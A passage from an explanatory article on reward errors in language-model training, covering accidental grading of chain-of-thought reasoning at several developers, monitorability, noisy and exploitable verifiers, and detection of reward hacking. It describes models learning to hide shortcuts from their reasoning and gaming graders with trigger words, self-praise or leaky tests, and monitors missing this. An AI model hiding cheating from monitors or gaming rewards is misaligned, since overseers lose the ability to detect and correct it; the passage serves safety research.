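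A recording fault in the same project had a larger effect. The log recorded an empty address for tools that don't take a web address as input. The check for repeated actions then failed, so the program received a novelty bonus each time it reran the same tool. Two versions of the program got stuck in the same way, repeatedly running a tool that always failed. One scored +44.4 and the other −8.1, because the log had recorded an address only for the second one's tool. The learning versions had already trained on these rewards, so correcting the log was not enough, and the whole comparison had to start again.

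After that repair, a bandit algorithm seemed to be ahead, but it had escaped a penalty for skipped actions mainly by switching to another tool that often failed. When Moutesidis recalculated the rewards with skipped actions counted as neutral, every comparison between the adaptive versions reversed. In a separate campaign, a missing software component produced about 777 error records for a tool that never reached any website. Those records inflated the error count but affected all versions equally.

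Running the program on a site known to work would expose several of these faults, because any failure there must come from the program's side.

### Rewards for the wrong part of an answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A single reward then adjusts the probability of every token in both the reasoning and the answer. Developers generally intend this, since good reasoning leads to good answers. But if the grader receives the reasoning along with the answer, the model can gain or lose reward for how the reasoning looks. This differs from a false reward, where the grader misjudges the answer but the reward is still meant for it.

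Developers have a particular motive to avoid rewarding or penalizing the content of a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training ordinarily shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to a highly rewarded answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things the model would lose reward for putting in its answer, such as an intention to misbehave, and an automated monitor can look for them.

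Suppose a model produces four solutions to a programming task. One is honest, and three use a shortcut that makes the tests pass without solving the problem. The grader can't recognise the shortcut from the code alone, but the model mentions it in its reasoning for two of the three. The table shows the GRPO calculation for this group.

| Solution | Reward, code only | Weight | Reward, code and reasoning | Weight |
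|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Shortcut, unmentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The grader that receives the reasoning gives three correct rewards out of four, instead of one. But training on these rewards encourages the unmentioned shortcut as strongly as the honest solution. The model can increase its reward by cheating less or by mentioning the cheating less, and the second may be easier to learn.

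The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to avoid, where appropriate, training a model's reasoning for any purpose except better outputs and actions. The Forum also declines to recommend that developers publish the reasoning, because public attention could pressure them to make it presentable.

### Three accidental exposures

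Three leading developers have nevertheless exposed reasoning to their reward software by accident. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases, the reasoning reached preference models, which are trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

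*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes an earlier error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders could also see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. The article praises OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem.

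OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built an automated system to detect training on reasoning, scanned earlier training runs, and found graders that had received the models' reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's *trajectories*, the complete records of its attempts at tasks. OpenAI had shared a draft of its account with Redwood and added information in response to Redwood's questions.

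*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's accompanying safety report. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

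If we assume that the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 unmentioned and 89 mentioned) became 126 by the end (about 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned). Unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The vocabulary fell by much more, 61%, so the model may have discussed the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly, or the measures may count different things. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

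Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although two runs can differ by chance.

### Scoring the same output twice

The simplest check is to read a sample of what the graders receive. Redwood suggests that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error, if the auditor knew what to look for. If 8% of samples contain reasoning that should not be there, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the audit would miss the problem 22% of the time, and at 0.01%, 99% of the time.

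Redwood Research also proposes a test that software can run on a large scale. It changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and has the same reward software score the episode again. This is the contingency test with everything else held constant, so no hidden common cause can interfere. Unlike in the usual contingency test, the desired ΔP is 0, because the reasoning isn't supposed to affect the reward.

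If a fixed program computes the reward, any change in the score proves that the reasoning affects it. If another language model does the grading, scores vary even when the text does not, so the developers must measure that variation first. Suppose the grader scores identical text twice and gives different scores on 3% of episodes. If scores differ on 12% of episodes after the reasoning changes, the reasoning very probably affects the score. If they differ on 3%, any influence is small or rare. The developers should also check whether scores rise or fall on average, since equal numbers of changes in both directions would do less to favour one style of reasoning.

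The result also depends on what replaces the original reasoning. Deleting the reasoning could lower the score simply because the grader penalizes missing text. Replacing it with bland reasoning avoids this problem but would reveal little if the original was also bland. To test whether a grader penalizes confessions, developers could add one to the reasoning and leave the answer unchanged. The same method works for other parts of an output that should not affect the score, such as a confident closing sentence.

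### Effects too small to detect

OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measurable effect on the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, based on how well a monitor can use the reasoning to detect certain behaviour, and the score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score was again unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In further experiments, it deliberately let graders score the reasoning. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change substantially, even though all but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had.

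Redwood Research found this evidence fairly reassuring. The reviewer estimated that it removed 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that an influence too small for these tests to detect could still matter over a very large training run.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a grader gives scores of 0 or 1 and gives a different score 3% of the time when it regrades the same text, and access to the reasoning lowers the average score by 0.001. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is √(0.03/1,000), or about 0.0055, which is more than five times the effect. The developers would need about 120,000 pairs for the effect to reach two standard errors. If a training run used this grader for 1.5 million episodes, the same effect would lower about 1,500 rewards from 1 to 0.

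Random pairs are even less informative if the influence is concentrated in a few episodes. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and loses reward only in those. If 1.5% of all trajectories were affected, these would be 15 in a million. A random sample of 1,000 affected trajectories would include about one such mention. Over the whole run, the model could still learn to stop mentioning the desire, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Inserting such statements would be a far more sensitive test, because the grader would lower the score in nearly every pair.

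Whether 15 in a million is enough to teach a model anything depends on the scale of training, which companies keep secret. The reviewer guessed that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were in affected trajectories and the reasoning changed the grader's verdict on 1% of those, about 1.5 billion tokens would have received altered rewards. To address this, OpenAI's experiments used more affected samples than the released models had, but Redwood notes that different properties of reasoning may change at different speeds. The experiments covered properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but not whether it occasionally reveals a dangerous goal.

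Redwood put the chance that the exposure had suppressed such revelations at about 3%. It also expected that an affected model would probably still reveal a damaging action in its reasoning when it attempted one. Developers are more likely to lose early evidence of the model's goals. If they then train later models on its outputs, those models could also learn not to reveal their goals.

A model's reasoning can become less informative for reasons other than graders seeing it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the source of the score OpenAI used, lists length penalties and new model designs among the possible causes. Redwood Research adds that rewards for the answer alone can change how a model writes its reasoning, and considers it very plausible that this matters more than the small accidental exposure at OpenAI. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder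 to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. A model's reasoning may therefore reveal less than it used to even if the developer's graders pass every paired test.

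## False rewards: random errors and errors a policy can exploit

A grader can receive the output it was meant to score and still give it the wrong score. These false rewards are a particular concern in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which developers use to train language models on mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a question, and a verifier gives each one a 1 or a 0. The verifier may compare the answer with an answer key or run unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code returns the expected results. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the weights described earlier, also called *group-relative advantages*. Adding the same amount to every reward would not change these advantages, so training depends on how much more often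 the verifier accepts good answers than bad ones.

### Error rates and the learning signal

Let a be the *false positive rate*, the share of bad answers that the verifier accepts, and b the *false negative rate*, the share of good answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a good answer gets 1 − b on average and a bad answer gets a, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

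This is the same factor that narrowed the gap between the delivery robot's two options when the app flipped scores at random. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 0.7. J can be very different from accuracy. If 90% of a model's answers are bad, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but its J is 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the observed rewards, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by J/σ. If p is the probability of a bad answer and η is the learning rate, then in their simplified model p changes at the rate

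dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers eventually almost disappear, however small J is. If J is zero, the policy drifts in no particular direction. If J is below zero, eventually almost all answers are bad. The formula also predicts no progress when p is 1, because the model never produces a good answer for the verifier to reward. When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python with different error rates, its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

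Two verifiers with the same J can differ in usefulness because σ depends on the kind of error they make. The table applies J/σ to large groups of answers.

| Verifier | J | Advantage gap if 2% of answers are good | Advantage gap if 98% are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Accepts 30% of bad answers | 0.7 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Rejects 30% of good answers | 0.7 | 6.0 | 1.5 |

On a hard question, false positives do more harm because far more wrong answers than correct ones pass. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the Python experiments with a J of 0.3, accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% for a clean verifier. False negatives matter more near the end of training. In the simplified model, the share of bad answers eventually falls as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them. Cutting the remaining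 share to a hundredth then takes about 10 times as long without false negatives and 100 times as long with them.

### Correcting the reward

If we know a and b, we can replace the observed rewards with numbers that are right on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted this method from work on noisy labels. Let x replace an observed 1, and let y replace an observed 0. A good answer should average 1 and a bad answer 0:

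(1 − b)x + by = 1

ax + (1 − a)y = 0

The second equation gives y = −ax/(1 − a). Putting this into the first gives x(1 − a − b)/(1 − a) = 1, and therefore

x = (1 − a)/J and y = −a/J

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A good answer passes 80% of the time, so it averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or about 1. A bad answer passes 10% of the time, so it averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.

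The correction amounts to subtracting a from the observed reward and dividing by J, which multiplies the variance of individual rewards by 1/J². This factor is about 2 when J is 0.7 and 100 when J is 0.1. If a and b are both 0.45, for example, an observed 1 becomes 5.5 and an observed 0 becomes −4.5. For a version of Q-learning, Wang and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed grows at most in proportion to 1/J². If J is 0, good and bad answers produce the same observed rewards, and no correction exists.

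The correction can matter a lot when an agent's behaviour affects how many rewards it gets. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps and earns 1 at every step. If errors turn 70% of these rewards into −1, the average observed reward per step is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the agent can increase its observed total by letting the pole fall, even though J is still positive, at 0.3. At this noise level, Q-learning averaged about 57 points with the raw rewards and 178 with the corrected ones.

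In GRPO, by contrast, correcting the rewards before calculating the advantages has no effect. If the observed rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the corrected ones are 1.29, −0.14, −0.14, −0.14. Both sets give advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. Gupta and Joshi explain that this is why correction methods for GRPO make their adjustment after the advantages are calculated.

Finding a and b is harder. Wang and colleagues estimate them by observing the reward for the same state and action many times and treating the most common value as true. In CartPole, this averaged 172 points, almost as good as when the rates were known. But the method requires the true reward for each state and action to be fixed and the errors to vary from one observation to the next. If a bug makes a verifier accept the same wrong answer every time, the most common value will be wrong.

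In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used human-checked outcomes instead. Their agents carried out tasks on a computer, and a model that can read images judged from the final screenshot whether each task was complete. Sumyk and Kosovan reserved a third of their 7,560 tasks for measuring the judge's errors, separately for macOS, Windows and Linux. Success rates were on average 5.1 percentage points higher after training on corrected rewards than after training on the judge's raw verdicts.

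Such measurements can go out of date. If the policy learns to produce screens that fool the judge, a rises, but the correction still uses the old figure. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) notes that corrections need only error rates, whereas predicting the harm from systematic errors requires knowing which outputs the verifier gets wrong.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An *exploitable error* is one that the policy can learn to cause. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, each with a different altered verifier. Before training, the model got 20.6% of the sums right.

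| Verifier used in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% |

The model that learned to write "Certainly" still solved the sum much as before. But once nearly every answer contained the word and got a reward of 1, there were almost no differences in reward left to learn from, so accuracy stopped rising. The "python" model wrote code and made up the code's output, so rewarding the word made a bad way of doing arithmetic more common.

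To predict which triggers do the most harm, the researchers calculated each output's advantage from its true reward and averaged it over the outputs that contain the trigger. They call this average the *conditional advantage*. A positive value means the trigger usually accompanies better answers. They then tried 51 three-word phrases as triggers, training a new copy of OLMo3-7B for each. Four of these show the pattern.

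| Phrase the verifier accepts | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The first two phrases were about equally strong signs of a bad answer, but only the more common one ruined the model, which ended up repeating its instructions over and over. The rarer one disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly. The phrases that accompanied good answers became more common as those answers did, and then training stalled.

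To be exploited, a trigger must also earn more reward than honest attempts at the task. When the verifier accepted "python" only half of the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was close to normal. When it accepted the word 80% of the time, the Qwen model started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps, probably because honest arithmetic came to earn more reward. The untrained model already got 53.3% of sums right when its answers were sampled less randomly, so it did not have to learn much before correct answers earned more than a trigger that worked half of the time. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never learned the exploit, because it never wrote "python" during training and so was never rewarded for it.

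A verifier's error rate at the start of training can be a poor predictor of how much its errors will harm the model. In one comparison, accuracy reached a plateau when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. When the researchers made it accept near misses on one side only, there were fewer false positives at the start but the results were worse, presumably because the model learned to aim too high or too low.

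Systematic false negatives were less harmful, since a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Judges can also have triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a language-model judge tended to accept the opening words of a solution even when no solution followed. About 94% of the policy's outputs came to consist only of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

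### When random noise does little harm

These collapses may seem to conflict with the findings of Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of answers. Reversing up to 20% of the groups left the average reward on validation problems within one percentage point of the clean result, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two points. These estimates are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points below the clean result to 1.8 points above it.

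Reversing the rewards of a whole group turns advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1 into −1, −1, +1, +1. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one. When p is 0.2, the average training signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength.

Both results hold because they concern different kinds of error. When errors are random and J is positive, a model can raise its expected reward only by giving more good answers. If an error is exploitable, the model can also raise its reward by triggering that error, which may be easier. A statement such as "training tolerates 20% noise" is therefore of little use in judging a verifier unless we know which answers it misjudges.

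Even random errors can hurt training. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing all the test results for a random 10% of individual answers lowered the best validation reward from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing the results for whole groups of answers at the same rate lowered it only to 0.891. J is the same in both cases, but errors in individual answers also distort the comparisons within a group. The researchers ran the individual reversals only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

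Some models also do much worse than J predicts. With half of its right answers rejected at random, OLMo3-7B reached 80.0% accuracy on the arithmetic task, compared with 93.5% after clean training. It might have caught up with more than 500 training steps. Short training does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B, in Gupta and Joshi's survey, collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, even though J was 0.4. With the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed.

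The effect of random errors also depends on the training method. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model. Training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. A smaller J weakens that pull, so noise can lower the final accuracy however long training lasts. In one study that used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points.

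Wrong answer keys cause another kind of error, which is not random but is also hard for a policy to trigger across questions. In one experiment, replacing 10% of the correct keys with the model's own wrong answers lowered its average score on five mathematics tests by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. A correction for random errors did not help, even when it used the true error rates.

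### Leaky unit tests

The next question is whether policies exploit the errors in tests that developers really use. Unit tests often accept wrong programs because they try only a few inputs. Unlike a random error, such a leak lets the same wrong program pass every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied these errors in a *preregistered* experiment, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the results.

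Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with everything else the same. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, which Zhang graded with the larger set, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5.

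This is good evidence against a large loss, but a smaller one could still matter. Training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on new tasks, so losing 0.75 points would remove a considerable part of the benefit.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that 47.57% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger set, such as tests that rejected correct code. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the larger set, so all the positive advantages went to programs that were false positives by that standard.

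Yet the share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and in the largest persistent leak all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating one trick. This makes sense given the arithmetic experiments, where the word "python" worked on every question, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually fails those for another. A right program and a wrong one that both pass also get the same advantage, so training does not favour the wrong one.

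Two other small models showed the same main patterns. A larger model with longer training might still find a weakness common to many tasks, such as a way to alter the tests. Leaky tasks were easy to identify before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked which passed only the original tests. On the tasks this check flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

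### Models that improve on random rewards

Zhang's model improved about as much with leaky tests as with better ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards effectively by coin toss. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, even though J was 0 and training should have had no direction. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong answer key added 24.1. Llama and OLMo models generally improved little with random or incorrect rewards, or got worse.

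Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. If accuracy within each type of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, which accounts for nearly half of the accuracy gained in training.

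The rule that ruined the arithmetic models, rewarding every response that contained "python", improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, whose answers were more often correct when they used code. Even without training, making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour code because of *clipping*, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so habits that are already common can gain more. When the researchers removed clipping, chance determined whether a run improved or got worse.

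Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to guide learning, and find gains in Llama and QwQ models too. In their account, random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, according to Gupta and Joshi's account of *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). That paper also found that only correct rewards gave steady gains on new arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training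 data ended, the weak and random rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

But memorised test answers cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports gains on newly generated problems. The researchers took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after training on more selective data had begun. They trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, a difference that must come from the models.

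With a second set of answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average, but almost all of this came from a single run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards can evidently lead to a large improvement by luck, so reporting only the best run would be misleading.

The prompt matters too. The same researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

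Some of the apparent gains may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, often underestimate what the untrained model can do. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% without any training.

The cause of the gains is still disputed, but the coin tosses contained no information about which answers were right. Even a real rise in accuracy is therefore not proof that the rewards are correct. Training the same model on random rewards and comparing the results is a more informative test. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than coin tosses did, so a developer who saw only the 29.1-point rise could easily have overestimated the verifier's contribution.

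## Statistical signs that a reward should not be trusted

Repeating a training run with random rewards takes as much computing as the original run and gives a result only at the end. Developers can get evidence sooner by regrading some outputs with a method they trust, comparing several graders, or looking at how the policy responds to its rewards. These checks are for rewards that have arrived, since waiting times are a better guide to missing ones.

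### Comparing rewards with a trusted sample

Suppose a verifier accepts 85% of the programs a model writes in training, while a reliable but slower grader accepts 75% of the same programs. The 10-point gap is the share of programs the verifier wrongly accepted minus the share it wrongly rejected. It may have wrongly accepted 10% and rejected none, or wrongly accepted 20% and rejected 10%. If both shares were 10%, the two acceptance rates would match even though a fifth of the rewards were false. Developers therefore need to compare the two grades program by program.

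A more common check compares training reward with *held-out accuracy*, the trusted score on questions that the model did not train on. The gap between them is harder to interpret because it grows both when rewards are false and when the model memorises its training questions. Regrading the training outputs separates the two causes. False rewards can widen the gap even if the model hasn't learned to exploit them. Zhang's leaky tests, for example, inflated the training reward mostly by rewarding mistakes the model already made.

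A gap that widens during training is more worrying. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used the model's most common answer to each question as the answer key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

The size of the trusted sample limits which error rates it can rule out. For example, 100 random checks that find no errors can't rule out an error rate of 3%. The trusted grader may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which a policy was trained against judges that reason before scoring. The policy learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and the separate judge the researchers used as their standard of quality.

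### Detecting when exploitation begins

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns high rewards without doing the intended task. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors could tell from a training log when reward hacking begins. In rubric-based training, a language model scores each answer against a list of criteria. The researchers added 0.5 to that score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a reassuring closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed structure. They used the score without the bonus as the trusted reward.

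They defined the onset as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature had both crossed a threshold. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result. Qwen3-4B began to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. On a test of health questions, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, down from 42.8 before training, whereas training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

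The monitors were language models that read three answers, with the policy's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. One monitor also saw the scores. The researchers compared the monitors with an agent that could choose which steps to read and could write code to count phrases.

| Feature and task | Onset (step) | Monitor without scores | Monitor with scores | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
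| Self-praise, following instructions | 478 | 332 | 290 | 482 |
| Particular words, following instructions | 116 | 169 | 190 | 132 |
| Fixed structure, following instructions | 301 | 283 | 263 | 383 |
| Particular words, health questions | 91 | missed | missed | 86 |
| Closing phrase, health questions | 68 | missed | missed | 75 |
| Self-praise, health questions | 460 | missed | missed | 454 |

Both monitors missed all three runs on health questions. In one, the model had learned to end its answers by inviting users to "feel free" to ask more. This looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads from a few answers to most of them, but the monitors judged each sampled step separately.

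The agent compared early answers with late ones, looked for a phrase or habit that had spread, and searched the steps in between. It was off by 20 steps on average, but used about 17 times as much text as the monitors. Its largest error was 82 steps, on the run where the exploit developed most gradually, but its estimate there still fell within the range given by the 12 combinations. The comparison covers only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

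A low rate of exploitation before training is weak evidence that exploitation will stay rare during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited one. Models that exploited a loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the median onset for a larger one with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model. But such a simulator can only predict exploits that somebody already knows how to detect.

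Earlier signs may exist inside the model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) measured how well models could predict what their tests would accept and how well they could reason about the difference between passing and being correct. Even while exploitation was still rare, these abilities forecast when it would take hold and how severe it would be.

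Developers also track how far a policy has moved from the original model, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit an easy-to-produce feature with little effect on the overall divergence. Suppose the original model ended 10% of its answers with "feel free to ask" and the trained policy always does, with nothing else changed. The divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 per answer. A harmless change in style that added 0.01 per token would add 5 over a 500-token answer, so the exploit would be easy to overlook.

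### Graders that make the same mistakes

When no trusted grader is available, developers can use several ordinary ones. If nine graders are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is right about 90% of the time. Graders that share training data or methods may make the same errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

Correlation measures how strongly errors coincide. Two independent graders that are each wrong 30% of the time are both wrong on 9% of questions. With a correlation of 0.39, they are both wrong on 0.09 + 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 17%. More generally, if each of k graders has an error with variance v, and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

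(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average of n independent graders would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of graders:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

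The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8%). In a simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time. The fact that some questions are hard for everyone explained only 6.8% of this gap, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of it. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

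Choosing graders that make different mistakes may help more than adding graders. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the same formula, the most correlated pair was worth 1.25 independent judges, and the least correlated pair was worth 1.7, most of what all nine provided. Everitt and colleagues' rule that more than 2q observation points can outvote q corrupt ones doesn't help if a shared mistake corrupts most of the points.

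The formula also applies to repeated verdicts from a single verifier. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a verifier's failures on eight responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Regrading 800 responses, eight for each of 100 questions, would then reveal about as much about the verifier's error rate as regrading 170 responses to different questions.

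### Trust based on the learner's own behaviour

An agent with neither a trusted sample nor a second grader can still observe how its own policy changes. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Monitor-Trust-Regulator, a three-part method that runs alongside an ordinary learning algorithm. It assumes that sound rewards make a policy settle, while unreliable ones keep pulling it in different directions.

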